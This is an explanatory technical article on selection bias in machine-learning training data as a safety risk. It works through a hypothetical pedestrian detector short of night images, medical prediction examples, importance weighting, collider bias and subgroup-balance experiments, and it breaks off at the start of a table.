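# Selection bias in training data as a safety risk for machine-learning systems, and how it is detected

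## What selection bias is and when it becomes a safety risk

Selection bias is a systematic difference between the cases in a dataset and the cases it should represent, caused by how cases entered the dataset. Survey researchers, epidemiologists and economists studied it for decades before it became a concern for engineers. It matters in machine learning because systems learn their behaviour from examples, and so tend to make more errors on the kinds of cases for which they have few examples.

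The *target population* of such a system is all the cases it will process in its intended use, at their real frequencies. *Selection* is any step, deliberate or not, that determines whether a case from this population enters the dataset. Examples include the choice of which hospital will supply the records, a volunteer's decision to enrol, and a filter that deletes blurred photographs. *Sampling bias* is the form of selection bias that arises when the cases are drawn. Many authors use the two terms interchangeably, but selection bias can also arise later, for instance when data cleaning unbalances a carefully drawn sample.

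In a hypothetical example, a car uses a camera system to detect pedestrians and brake for them. Of the pedestrians it must detect in use, 70% appear by day and 30% at night. Its engineers recorded their first dataset mostly during working hours, so 95% of the images show daytime scenes and 5% show night scenes.

Those percentages are hypothetical, but published datasets can be more lopsided. Takken and You (2026), in *NightSteps*, reviewed the public datasets for a related task, predicting whether a pedestrian is about to cross the road. They found no night clips in PIE, which they describe as the most commonly used of these datasets, and only three among the 347 clips in JAAD. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026) note in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* that EuroCity Persons, a collection of street scenes for pedestrian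 detection, includes night images but has considerably more labelled daytime images. They add that night images are scarce because collecting and annotating them across many places, cameras and lighting conditions is costly and hard to scale.

### The selection indicator

Write x for what the system receives, here the camera image, and y for the correct answer, here whether and where a pedestrian stands in the image. Now give every case in the target population a third variable, S, which equals 1 if the case entered the dataset and 0 if it did not. Zadrozny (2004), in *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias*, brought this device into machine learning from econometrics. The target population follows the distribution P(x, y). The developers only ever hold cases with S = 1, so their dataset follows P(x, y | S=1), the distribution of inputs and answers among the cases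 that got in. Selection bias exists when the two differ:

P(x, y | S=1) ≠ P(x, y)

Bayes' rule locates the difference:

P(x, y | S=1) = P(x, y) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1)

The fraction is a case's chance of entering the dataset divided by the average chance. If every case has the same chance, the fraction is 1 everywhere and the dataset matches the target population, apart from random sampling variation. For the pedestrian detector, the fraction is above 1 for daytime scenes and below 1 for night scenes.

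The formula also shows when reweighting cannot correct a bias. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues, 2008) assumes that every case in the target population has a non-zero chance of selection. Under that assumption, someone who knew the exact chances could weight each case to recover the true distribution. PIE has no night clips, so it violates the assumption for any system that will drive after dark, and reweighting its clips cannot provide evidence about conditions at night.

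*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives a medical example. The target population is the population of the United States, the dataset comes from a single hospital, and S indicates whether a person attended that hospital. Income, education and disability status influence who attends, but the model predicts heart disease from age, sex and diabetes, so its inputs do not include the causes of selection.

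### Neighbouring problems

Several other defects produce similar symptoms but call for different remedies. The most familiar is random sampling error, the chance deviation of any finite sample from its population. In *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias*, Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013) distinguish it from selection bias by noting that larger samples tend to remedy sampling error but do not remedy selection bias. (They call sampling error "sample bias".) If the detector's engineers recorded ten times as many images but kept the same working hours, still only about 5% of the images would be taken at night.

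Wrong labels are errors in the label y, and they can occur even when the images match the target population perfectly. For example, an annotator may overlook a man in a dark coat. A dataset can easily have wrong labels and also lack night scenes, and it then needs both better annotation and better sampling, because neither fixes the other problem.

Prejudice in past decisions is harder to distinguish from selection bias, because people commonly call it bias too. Google's training material for developers lists it separately as historical bias, with the example of a city's housing data from the 1960s, when discriminatory lending affected home prices. Such a dataset could contain every sale in the city. Then S equals 1 for every case, P(x, y | S=1) equals P(x, y), and comparing the dataset with the population would show no difference. The data accurately describe unjust conditions, and whether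 a model should reproduce them depends on the model's purpose.

Finally, the world may change after deployment, even though the dataset may have matched its population when it was collected. In *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, Amos Storkey imagines a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, which then change because of a public smoking ban. *Sample Selection Bias in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chauhan, Clifton and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes such a shift, after which the system faces a different population, from selection bias, where the dataset's population is a part of the target population. Measuring a mismatch between old training data and new field data is not enough to tell which of the two happened, because that requires knowing how the data were collected.

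### Three ways in which selection can depend on a case

How much harm selection does depends on what determines whether a case enters the dataset. Statisticians already had terms for this, because a case that never entered the dataset is a case with missing data. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (2026) explicitly treats selection as a missing-data problem.

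**Selection can be unrelated to anything relevant.** Suppose a disk fails and destroys a random tenth of the detector's images. S depends on neither x nor y, so the remaining images are still a random sample, and the only effect is a smaller dataset. Statisticians call this *missing completely at random*.

**Selection that depends only on observed inputs.** The engineers record mostly by day, and the hour shows in the brightness of the image. S depends on x, but among images that look alike, those with a pedestrian were no more and no less likely to enter the dataset than those without. Statisticians call this *missing at random*, a poor name for something that is plainly not random. It leaves the relation between input and answer intact, which follows from applying Bayes' rule once more:

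P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x) × P(S=1 | x, y) / P(S=1 | x)

If S depends on x alone, the numerator and denominator are equal and P(y | x, S=1) = P(y | x). The night images in the dataset are therefore accurate examples of night, but there are very few of them, and Zadrozny points out that estimates are less certain in regions with few sampled cases.

The condition holds only if x includes every variable through which selection and outcome are connected. In Zadrozny's example, a model predicts the side effects of a treatment. Doctors decide who receives it, so the model's inputs must include whatever information the doctors used, even facts that have no direct effect on the side effects. The same problem can arise in crossing prediction. If all the footage comes from one city, and people there step into the road more readily than elsewhere, the same posture at the kerb indicates a higher chance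 of crossing in the dataset than in the target population, unless the model also receives the city as an input. Under standard assumptions, P(y | x) can be recovered from selected data if and only if S and y are independent given x. This is a 2014 result by Bareinboim and colleagues, restated in *Information Theoretic Measures of Causal Influences during Transient Neural Events* (2022).

**Selection that depends on the outcome.** A hospital wants to predict which patients will deteriorate after discharge, and it records the outcome at a follow-up visit. Some patients are too ill to attend, so among people with the same age, diagnosis and test results, those who got worse are less likely to appear in the dataset. A model trained on this dataset will underestimate the risk for similar patients. The missing outcomes are *missing not at random*, which means that whether a value is missing depends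 on the value itself, even after accounting for everything observed. The fraction in the last formula no longer equals 1, and the developers cannot compute it from their own data because they don't have the outcomes of patients who missed the visit.

In a milder variant, S depends only on the label y. Developers who deliberately gather equal numbers of images with and without pedestrians change the proportion of the two labels, but Storkey notes that this kind of change is easy to correct once the true proportion is known.

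Storkey also uses "sample selection bias" only for selection that depends on the outcome, and classes selection on inputs alone as "covariate shift", a change only in the distribution of x. Zadrozny counts both as biased samples. Her broader usage is more practical for safety work, because a shortage of night images can lead to injury in either case, and the people who must find it will rarely know at the outset what drove the selection.

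### Common routes into a biased dataset

*Convenience* is probably the most common cause of selection bias. In another of Zadrozny's examples, biologists have more records of animal species from regions that are easy to reach. Even a dataset made to fill a gap can be shaped by convenience. Takken and You recorded their own night footage in the centre of Amsterdam between 10:30 and 11:30 pm on a single evening in May, and took the rest from YouTube videos of five other cities. The resulting dataset is far better than three clips, but it contains only what somebody happened to film.

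*Volunteers* select themselves. Chauhan and colleagues mention UK Biobank, a British health database whose volunteers may not resemble the general population. *Non-response* occurs when researchers approach the right people but some decline. In Storkey's example, a survey in a railway station reaches leisure travellers but misses commuters who have no time to stop.

*Survivorship* removes cases that did not last until the data were recorded. For example, researchers who keep only complete records leave out patients who died or dropped out before the study ended. Similarly, a sensor may be more likely to fail in the conditions that produce extreme readings, so its log contains too few of them.

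*Exclusion during cleaning* is easy to overlook because removing poor data looks like careful work. Storkey gives the example of discarding illegible characters from a handwriting collection. If people write certain characters less clearly than others, those characters become rarer in the data. The same can happen with pedestrians. To prepare NightSteps, Takken and You cut their videos down to passages in which pedestrians are clearly visible, used an existing detection model, YOLOv8, to locate them, and dropped detections below a confidence of 0.35. Both steps are reasonable ways to get usable material, but they favour pedestrians who are easy to see, while a safety engineer most needs data on those whom a detector misses in the dark.

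The same route can produce different kinds of dependence. For example, survey non-response that varies only with age, which the researchers know, is selection on an observed input. But if people decline to respond because of the opinion the survey asks about, the opinions are missing not at random.

### When the bias endangers people

Most datasets have some selection bias, and much of it is harmless. It becomes a safety risk when the under-sampled cases occur in use, the model gets them wrong, and the errors can injure someone.

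Each of these conditions can fail. A detector for cars sold only in Spain is not harmed by a lack of Norwegian snow in its training data. A model may also handle rare cases well if the features that distinguish them don't affect the correct answer; Chauhan and colleagues stress that selection bias does not always lead to wrong predictions. And some errors are annoying but not dangerous. Google describes a model that misclassifies lukewarm book reviews because it was trained on reviews from a website where most reviewers had strong opinions.

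All three conditions are plausible for the pedestrian detector. Night driving is certain to occur. George and colleagues report that detectors often perform worse at night, when glare, sensor noise and poor visibility change how people look on camera. Darkness would make detection harder even with a perfectly balanced dataset, but the shortage of night data also contributes. They reduced the rate of missed pedestrians at night by training on artificial night images, and reduced it further by adding real ones. The third condition is met because automatic emergency braking relies on the detection.

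One deployed example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Liu and colleagues, its developers trained it on data from just three healthcare systems before deploying it nationally, and critics later faulted it for generalising poorly. Liu and colleagues think that estimating its performance on the wider population beforehand might have prevented the problem. That is a judgement in hindsight, and a model can do badly in new hospitals for other reasons, but the narrow source of the training data was a warning sign before deployment.

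How often a condition occurs is a poor guide to how much a gap in the data matters. *Representativeness* is how closely the frequencies in a dataset match those in the target population. *Coverage*, which some standards call completeness, is whether every relevant condition or combination of conditions occurs often enough in the dataset, regardless of how common it is in that population. A random sample of all driving would be highly representative and free of selection bias, but it may still be unsafe to train on because it would contain almost no pedestrians on unlit roads in heavy rain.

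### Why a random test set shares the bias

Developers normally test a model by splitting the dataset at random, training on one part and measuring errors on the other. This protects against a model that has merely memorised its training examples, but not against selection bias, because selection happened before the split. Chauhan and colleagues define the study population as the data that developers divide into training, validation and test sets. They distinguish it from the target population, which they represent with data from deployment or from an independent external source.

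In the notation above, a random split assigns cases without regard to x or y, so the training and test sets both follow P(x, y | S=1). The test score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the average error among cases with S = 1. But the safety of the car's passengers and the people in the road depends on the average error over P(x, y), which this procedure does not estimate. A bigger test set only makes the estimate for S = 1 more precise. Cross-validation, which repeats the split and averages the results, has the same limitation because every part comes from the same selected pool.

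A random fifth of the pedestrian detector's images will again be about 95% day and 5% night. Forcing both parts of the split to have identical proportions preserves the imbalance exactly. *Improving Semantic Coverage in AI Test & Evaluation through Generative Augmentation* (2026) deliberately builds a test set of this kind, with 1,000 day images and 100 night images from the driving dataset BDD100K, to study conditions that are under-represented in testing. Any overall score on such a set mostly measures daytime performance. The detector can miss many pedestrians after dark and still pass, and its developers will have no reason to look further unless they compare the test set with the roads where the car will drive.

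## How a skewed sample produces systematic errors

### The wrong mix of cases

Suppose the pedestrian detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Suppose also that both rates are the same in the test set as on the road, because the few night images the engineers have are ordinary night images. The overall miss rate still comes out wrong:

| | Share of test set | Share in use | Miss rate | Weight |
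|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 70% | 2% | 0.74 |
| Night | 5% | 30% | 20% | 6 |
| Overall miss rate | 2.9% | 7.4% | | |

Suppose a car misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night, and night scenes contain 5% of the pedestrians in the test but 30% of those on the road. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9% in the test and 0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 20% = 7.4% on the road. The engineers expect the car to miss about one pedestrian in 34, but it misses about one in 14. Night scenes also produce only about a third of the misses in the test but four-fifths of those on the road, so engineers who fix the most common test failures first will start with daytime scenes when they should start with night scenes.

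The last column lists *importance weights*, which scale how much each case counts so that the dataset matches the target population. A night pedestrian counts 0.30/0.05 = 6 times and a daytime pedestrian 0.70/0.95 ≈ 0.74 times. With these weights, the test set gives the right answer, 1.4% + 6.0% = 7.4%.

This works for any selection if the weights are right. Let L(x, y) be the cost of the model's error on a case, here 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection, and give each case the weight

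w(x, y) = P(S=1) / P(S=1 | x, y)

Then the weighted average cost in the dataset equals the true average cost, which statisticians call the *risk*:

E[w(x, y) × L(x, y) | S=1] = E[L(x, y)]

This follows because the weight is the inverse of the fraction in the earlier formula for P(x, y | S=1), so the two cancel and leave P(x, y). Cortes and colleagues add that if selection depends on x alone, developers can estimate the weights without new labels by counting how often each kind of input occurs in the dataset and in a large unlabelled sample from the target population.

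The cancellation requires the non-zero chance of selection mentioned earlier. Vogel, Achab and colleagues (2020) express this condition in *Weighted Empirical Risk Minimization* by saying that the training distribution "dominates" the target distribution. If the engineers had no night images, the night term would vanish. The correct daytime weight would be 0.70, and the weighted estimate would be 0.70 × 2% = 1.4%, even further from the truth than the raw test score. Very small selection chances also cause trouble because they produce very large weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) cites work showing that the resulting errors can become excessive when the selection bias is strong.

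The largest weight also limits how far the true miss rate can exceed the test figure. No case in the example has a weight above 6, so the true miss rate is at most six times the test figure, or 17.4%. It would reach that level if every miss in the test had happened at night.

The same multiplication applies to the guarantees of learning theory. Condurache, in *A Safety View on Generalization for Machine Learning*, bases a safety argument on such guarantees, which limit a model's error on cases it has not seen. In the simplest one, developers pick a model from C candidates and it makes no mistakes on m training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error on new cases is then at most

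(ln C + ln(1/δ)) / m

With a million candidates, 1,850 examples and δ = 1%, the error limit is about 1%. But the guarantee assumes that the examples and the new cases come independently from the same distribution. If the examples come from the 95:5 dataset, a model with 1% error on that distribution can still have a 20% miss rate at night (0.05 × 20% = 1%), and therefore a 6% error on the road. Condurache lists an "inappropriate sample" and missing rare events among the safety concerns for machine learning.

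### Selection on inputs alone

The calculation above held the two miss rates fixed. A shortage of night images in training can also raise the night miss rate, by an amount that depends on the model.

When selection depends only on the inputs, which Storkey calls covariate shift, P(y | x) stays the same. A model that learned this relation exactly would therefore work everywhere, whatever the proportions of inputs in its training data. Statisticians call a model *correctly specified* if some setting of its parameters reproduces the true relation, and *misspecified* otherwise.

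Suppose that 20% of the faint upright shapes a camera picks up at the roadside are pedestrians by day and 60% are pedestrians at night, when even a person close by may look faint. Suppose also that the shapes are split between day and night in the same proportion as the images. Given enough images, a model that takes brightness into account will learn both percentages as well from the skewed dataset as from a representative one.

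A cruder model that ignores brightness must give every faint shape the same probability. Under the usual training objectives, the best single number is the average over the training data, which is 0.95 × 20% + 0.05 × 60% = 22% for the skewed dataset and would be 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 60% = 32% for data that matched the road. If the car brakes whenever the probability exceeds 30%, the model from the skewed dataset never brakes for a faint shape, even at night, when most of them are people. Weighting the training data to match the road would give 32%, and the car would brake for every faint shape, including the four in five daytime shapes that are not people. That is a better compromise for the real road, but no weighting can make a single probability correct for both day and night.

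Hidetoshi Shimodaira proved in 2000 that, given enough data, a correctly specified model learns the true relation without weights, and adding them only makes its estimates noisier. He also proved that a misspecified model converges to the best approximation for the distribution it is trained on, so it needs weights to reach the best approximation for the target population. Zadrozny similarly distinguished in 2004 between classifiers that, with unlimited data, depend only on P(y | x) and those that also depend on how common each input is.

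In practice the weights are estimates, and errors in them affect the model too. Cortes and colleagues showed that, for a family of methods that includes support vector regression and kernel ridge regression, inexact weights change the model's risk by at most a constant times their distance from the correct weights. The constant shrinks as developers increase the regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model simple.

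A large neural network can represent separate relations for day and night, but it still has to learn the night relation from night images, so "enough data" in Shimodaira's result means enough night images.

### Selection on the outcome

When the outcome affects who enters the dataset, P(y | x) itself changes, and a perfectly flexible model will learn the wrong relation.

The standard example is a medical test that is positive in 90% of people with a disease (its sensitivity) and negative in 90% of people without it (its specificity). Researchers try it on 5,000 people with the disease and 5,000 without it. It gives 4,500 true positives and 500 false positives, so 90% of the people who test positive in this sample have the disease. This share is the test's *positive predictive value*.

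A clinic then uses the test on 10,000 people, of whom 2%, or 200, have the disease. The test gives 180 true positives, plus 980 false positives among the 9,800 healthy people. The positive predictive value is 180/1,160, or about 15.5%. The test's error rates for sick and healthy people are the same as in the study, but about five out of six positive results are now false.

Epidemiologists deliberately select on the outcome in case-control studies, which compare people who have a disease with people who do not. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* notes that people with a rare disease are more likely to enter such a study than people without it. This is a sensible way to study rare diseases, since a random sample would contain few patients. But a model trained on the same data to output probabilities will overestimate the risk of disease in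 the general population. It might give a person with a positive test a 90% chance of disease, and that figure will appear correct when checked on a random split of the study data.

As Storkey noted, the correction is easy if developers know the true prevalence. In the example, people with the disease were 49 times as likely to enter the study as people without it. Dividing the model's odds of 9 to 1 by 49 gives odds of about 0.18 to 1, or a probability of 15.5%.

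This correction assumes that selection depends only on the outcome, so that the patients in the study resemble patients in general, but often they don't. *Machine learning for medical imaging* gives the example of a dataset from a population study, whose members may differ from the people doctors refer to hospital. If a hospital study contained mainly advanced cases, which are easier to recognise, sensitivity in the general population might be 60% instead of 90%. The positive predictive value would then be about 11%, and knowing the prevalence would not reveal the lower sensitivity.

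The same effect can occur in the pedestrian detector. Its engineers might train it on equal numbers of image regions with and without a pedestrian, but on the road perhaps one region in a thousand contains one. With 90% sensitivity and specificity, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be correct. The obvious response is to raise the detector's alarm threshold, but it will then miss more pedestrians.

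### Associations that exist only in the data

Selection can also create a relationship between two unrelated things. In a town of 10,000 people, 10% have disease A and, independently, 10% have disease B. So 100 people have both, 900 have only A, 900 have only B and 8,100 have neither. The hospital admits everyone with at least one of the diseases and nobody else.

Among the 1,000 patients with B, 100 also have A, the same 10% rate as in the town. All 900 patients without B have A, because otherwise they would not be in the hospital. Someone who studied only the hospital's records could conclude that B protects against A.

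Berkson (1946) described this kind of error, now called Berkson's fallacy, in *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*. Snoep, Morabia and colleagues (2014), in *A structural approach to Berkson's fallacy*, summarise his point that two diseases that are independent in the general population can become "spuriously associated" in case-control studies based on hospital patients.

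Real admission is less absolute, and a formula covers the general case. The *odds ratio* measures how strongly two conditions go together, and 1 means no association. Selection multiplies it by

P(S=1 | both) × P(S=1 | neither) / (P(S=1 | only A) × P(S=1 | only B))

Suppose a hospital admits 2% of people with neither disease, 20% of those with just one and 36% of those with both. Admission then multiplies the odds ratio between the diseases by 0.36 × 0.02 / (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.18, so two diseases that are unrelated in the population have a strong negative association among patients. With the other three rates fixed, this factor could reach 1 only if the hospital admitted 200% of people with both diseases, which is impossible. Other combinations of rates can produce a positive association. Griffith, Morris and colleagues (2020) explain in *Collider bias undermines our understanding of COVID-19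 disease risk and severity* that the sign depends on whether the two causes together raise the chance of selection by more or less than the product of their separate effects.

The general name for this effect is *collider bias*, because two causes "collide" in the variable that determines selection. It can easily mislead experts. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* describes a medical paper in which a well-known professor found a negative correlation between arteriosclerosis and cancer in autopsy records. Two critics showed with a simple numerical example that different death risks could produce this correlation even if the diseases were unrelated among the living.

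Early COVID-19 data had the same problem. In Griffith and colleagues' simplified account of British testing policy up to late April 2020, health workers were tested because of their job, and other people were tested only if their symptoms were severe enough for hospital. Suppose 20% of infected health workers and 10% of other infected people become severely ill. Among the infected people tested, 20% of health workers are severe cases, compared with 100% of everyone else. Health workers' risk therefore appears to be a fifth of other people's, when it is actually double. According to *Causal inference methods for systematic reviews*, early studies that used the available test data did make health work look protective against severe COVID-19.

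Many characteristics besides occupation were related to who got tested for COVID-19. Griffith and colleagues examined UK Biobank when 1,410 of its 486,967 participants had testing data. Of the 2,556 characteristics they checked, 811 (32%) were associated with having been tested, including frailty, medication, air pollution and socio-economic status. Any of these could appear linked to infection in the tested group merely because it affected who got a test.

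ACE inhibitors, a common kind of blood pressure drug, are another example. In data from a symptom-tracking app, people who took these drugs were twice as likely to report COVID-19 infection, even after adjustment for age, sex, weight and several illnesses. An earlier, smaller version of the same data had given an odds ratio above four. Among app users who had been tested, the drugs appeared mildly protective. Griffith and colleagues think the simplest explanation is that selection differed between the three groups. They cannot prove this, but it's hard to think of a biological effect that would change direction depending on whether people had been tested.

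A false association is not always harmful when the goal is only prediction. Griffith and colleagues point out that a model of test results developed in London should work in the north-east of England if the same factors decide who gets tested there. It will do worse at predicting infection in the whole population. The model would associate being a health worker with mild disease, and a hospital that used it to allocate beds would underestimate the danger to its own staff.

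Engineers can build a collider into their data collection. Suppose a fleet of cars uploads a clip whenever the driver brakes hard or the detector's confidence is low. In the uploaded clips, every high-confidence detection comes with hard braking, because high-confidence clips without it were not uploaded. A model trained to predict braking from these clips would predict hard braking whenever the detector's confidence was high.

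### Why more records do not cure it

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician, published an identity in 2018 that shows how little a large dataset may be worth under selection bias. Take a population of N cases, of which n enter the dataset. Let Y be the quantity of interest, with standard deviation σ, and let ρ be the correlation across the whole population between Y and the selection indicator S. Then

mean in dataset − mean in population = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

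The identity is exact and follows from writing the covariance of S and Y in two ways. Let f = n/N be the fraction selected. The covariance equals f times the difference between the two means. It also equals ρ × σ × √(f(1 − f)), because √(f(1 − f)) is the standard deviation of S, which is 1 for a fraction f of cases and 0 for the rest. Setting the two expressions equal and dividing by f gives the identity.

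Suppose a dataset contains one million records from a population of ten million, and the correlation ρ between a record's value and its inclusion in the dataset is 0.01, too weak to see in a plot. The error in the mean, measured in standard deviations, is ρ times the square root of the ratio of excluded to included records, or 0.01 × √9 = 0.03. A simple random sample has a typical error of 1/√n standard deviations, which equals 0.03 when n is about 1,100. The million records therefore estimate this mean about as accurately as 1,100 random ones.

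Suppose a system misses 7.4% of pedestrians, and encounters that end in a miss are slightly less likely to enter the dataset. If about 8.9% of misses and 10.1% of other encounters enter, the correlation between a miss and entry into the dataset is −0.01. The dataset then gives a miss rate of about 6.6%, which is about 0.8 percentage points too low. The usual formula for a confidence interval gives a margin of only 0.05 points either way, so a reader who took the interval at face value would be almost certain of a wrong number.

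The engineers' first dataset is far less accurate. It put the miss rate at 2.9% instead of 7.4%, an error typical of a simple random sample of only 34 pedestrians. If they had recorded 100,000 pedestrians out of a billion encounters, an error of that size would imply a correlation of about −0.002 between a pedestrian being recorded and being missed.

More images from the same working hours would not close the gap of 4.5 points, because ρ grows with the fraction selected.

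### Experiments that varied the make-up of the training data

The arithmetic gives the average error rate when each group's error rate is known. Studies have to measure how much a group's error rate depends on its share of the training data, and their results vary.

In the best-known early experiment, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained neural networks to recognise 14 diseases in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays (*Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, 2020). They set the share of women in the training data to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% and repeated the experiment with 20 random splits. To rule out the prevalence effect, they kept the number of images per disease equal for men and women. They measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with the disease above a random patient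 without it.

Models trained on X-rays from only one sex did consistently worse on the other. Even when the minority sex made up 25% of the training data, average performance on that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Training on balanced data did not measurably reduce performance on either sex compared with training on that sex alone. The pattern held with two other network designs and a second X-ray collection.

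More recent work often finds smaller effects. *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* (2026) examines models of normal brain anatomy, which researchers use to measure how far a person deviates from the norm. Errors in these deviations were higher when the training set had ten women for every man, or ten men for every woman, than when it was representative, with standardised coefficients of 0.089 and 0.083 respectively. At four to one, the coefficients were 0.031 and 0.046. Errors tended to be lower for people of the over-represented sex, and the gap widened as the imbalance grew.

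*An investigation of race bias in deep learning-based segmentation of prostate MRI* (2025) reports on models that outline the prostate in scans. The models performed best for both Black and White patients when trained on equal numbers of each. The difference between the groups was statistically significant only when the training data contained no Black patients (p = 0.03). The test set had only 32 matched pairs, so it could easily have missed a moderate gap at the other racial proportions in the training data, and one p-value of 0.03 among several comparisons is not strong evidence of a gap.

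In some experiments, giving a group a larger share of the training data did not make the model more accurate on that group. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, varied one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, keeping the total amount of training data constant, for many groupings in four image and text datasets. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. But a skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none of them. Neither a group's rarity in the original training data nor the model's poor initial performance on it reliably predicted whether a larger share would help.

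One hypothesis is that the effect of changing the proportions of groups in the training data depends on how the model represents those groups internally. In the simplest demonstration, a model sorts coloured handwritten digits into odd and even. Changing the proportion of red and green digits has almost no effect, because colour is irrelevant to the task and the model's internal representation largely ignores it. Changing the proportion of digits above and below five has a large effect, because the model has to recognise a 7 before it can classify it as odd.

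They also prove a limit that applies when developers retrain only the model's last layer. Let ε be the *total variation distance* between the two groups' internal representations among cases with the same label. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Changing the groups' shares of the training data can then change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε plus the change in overall accuracy. If ε is 0.01 and overall accuracy stays constant, a group's accuracy can change by at most two percentage points. A large ε makes a large effect possible but does not guarantee one, though in the experiments groups with greater separation tended to be more sensitive to their shares.

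Alloula and colleagues then tested this on two large models for X-ray images. Balancing the fine-tuning data by sex or race made little difference, but balancing it by imaging procedure or view, such as frontal or lateral, raised the average accuracy across groups by two to three percentage points.

This seems to contradict Larrazabal and colleagues, who found a clear effect of sex on the same type of image. The training method probably explains part of the difference. Larrazabal and colleagues started with a model trained on everyday photographs, then trained the whole network on X-rays with the chosen mix of sexes. In their main experiments, Alloula and colleagues adjusted only the last layer of a model already trained on both groups. When they trained entire networks, the effects became up to ten times as steep. An existing medical model that developers adapt may therefore be little affected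 by an imbalance that would harm a model they trained themselves, but only if the original training data covered the group.

Collecting more data from a neglected group can also fail to help because the new data come from a different source. *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (Tan, Shen and Chen, 2026) used intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to train models on 1,000 patients from one hospital, add 1,000 from another, and measure the change in accuracy for each ethnic group. Increasing a group's share of the data was not statistically significantly related to the change in accuracy for that group. At one hospital, adding data from any source improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Choosing donor hospitals whose patients were statistically similar to the target patients didn't reliably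 help either.

The test sets held 400 patients each, so the smaller groups had few test cases and the study could have missed a modest benefit. Models did tend to be more accurate when their average prediction was closer to the group's actual outcome rate. This is partly arithmetic, since a model that predicts death for 10% of a group in which 30% die must be wrong about at least 20% of the group. But it also fits the prevalence example, because a model trained on data from a hospital with a different death rate learns the wrong base rate.

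None of these experiments involved driving, but the share of night images in driving data may matter too. Day and night differ in the image itself, as do the X-ray views and the sources of skin images whose share mattered. George and colleagues' detectors also missed fewer pedestrians at night after real night images were added to the training data.

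## Stating the target population and tracing how the data were selected

To look for selection bias, developers have to know what the dataset should represent. They therefore start by writing down the system's intended use and turning it into measurable conditions, with how often each is expected to occur. They then list every step that determines which cases reach the dataset and count how many drop out at each one.

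### From intended use to measurable conditions

Defining a target population takes more than a statement of purpose such as "the car brakes for pedestrians". Engineers of vehicles and aircraft use an *operational design domain*, a written list of the conditions in which a system should work safely. For a pedestrian detector, the list might include urban and rural roads, speeds up to 80 km/h, day and night, and rain but not snow. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the description's taxonomy, which lists the parameters and their ranges, from its ontology, which records how the parameters depend on each other. For example, an aircraft's landing speed depends on weather and visibility.

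Ranges of conditions don't specify how often each condition should appear in the data, and developers have noticed this omission. For *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (2023), Heyn, Knauss and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners who work on machine learning for critical systems, mainly in the car and telecommunications industries. One who works on automated driving asked, "How much of it (the data) should be in darkness?" Another recalled being told to collect data under varying weather conditions and asked what that meant. Six of the ten complained that nobody had specified how varied the data should be or when a dataset would be complete.

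Safety requirements depend on these frequencies too. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, defines a model's probability of failure as its average error rate when inputs occur as often as they do in use, like the 7.4% calculated for the pedestrian detector. Pai's example is a system that warns pilots when their aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. The safety assessment allows the sign detector to fail on 4 flights in 10,000. Pai tightens this to 2 in 10,000, assuming that an average flight lasts four hours and passes two signs. If aircraft passed far more signs, a detector that met the requirement could still be too unreliable.

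In *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, Wiesbrock (2026) proposes that the description of an operational design domain include how often each kind of input occurs, so that everyone tests against the same population. Without these frequencies, two careful testers can reach different results. For example, a system that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs scores 94% on a test set of 90% cats and 10% dogs, but 86% if those proportions are reversed.

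A real operating domain has far more than two classes. Ten conditions with four possible values each give more than a million combinations, and no one can look up a frequency for each. Wiesbrock, whose main example is obstacle detection for automatic trains, asks engineers only for the frequency of each condition separately and for rules on how the conditions influence one another. An algorithm then calculates the frequencies of the combinations.

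The frequency of each condition alone does not determine how often the conditions occur together. If 30% of pedestrians appear at night and 10% appear in rain, pedestrians out on rainy nights could make up anywhere from 0% to 10% of the total. The figure is 3% only if rain and darkness are independent, which they may not be, since people can put off a walk until the rain stops.

Engineers also have to decide how finely to divide the conditions. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing until cases in the same class are about equally likely to fail. "Night" would be too broad a class if the detector missed 10% of pedestrians under street lamps and 40% on unlit roads. Wiesbrock concedes that developers with realistic resources can hardly apply this rule systematically, but he considers a rough model better than none.

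For a medical device, the corresponding description is of the patient population. "Patients at risk of sepsis" is too vague to compare with a dataset. A usable description would give the patients' ages and main illnesses, the type of hospital and ward, the point in their care at which the model makes its prediction, and the share of patients in each group. It should also cover how staff take the measurements, because a model may depend on a blood test that some hospitals order for everyone and others order only for patients who already look ill.

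### Counting the cases lost at each step

The next document is a flow table, similar to the diagrams in which medical researchers account for every patient who left a trial. Each row is a step in the selection, and the columns separate the conditions that matter. For the pedestrian detector's first dataset, it could look like this:

| Pedestrians remaining | Day | Night | Night share |
|---|---|---|---|
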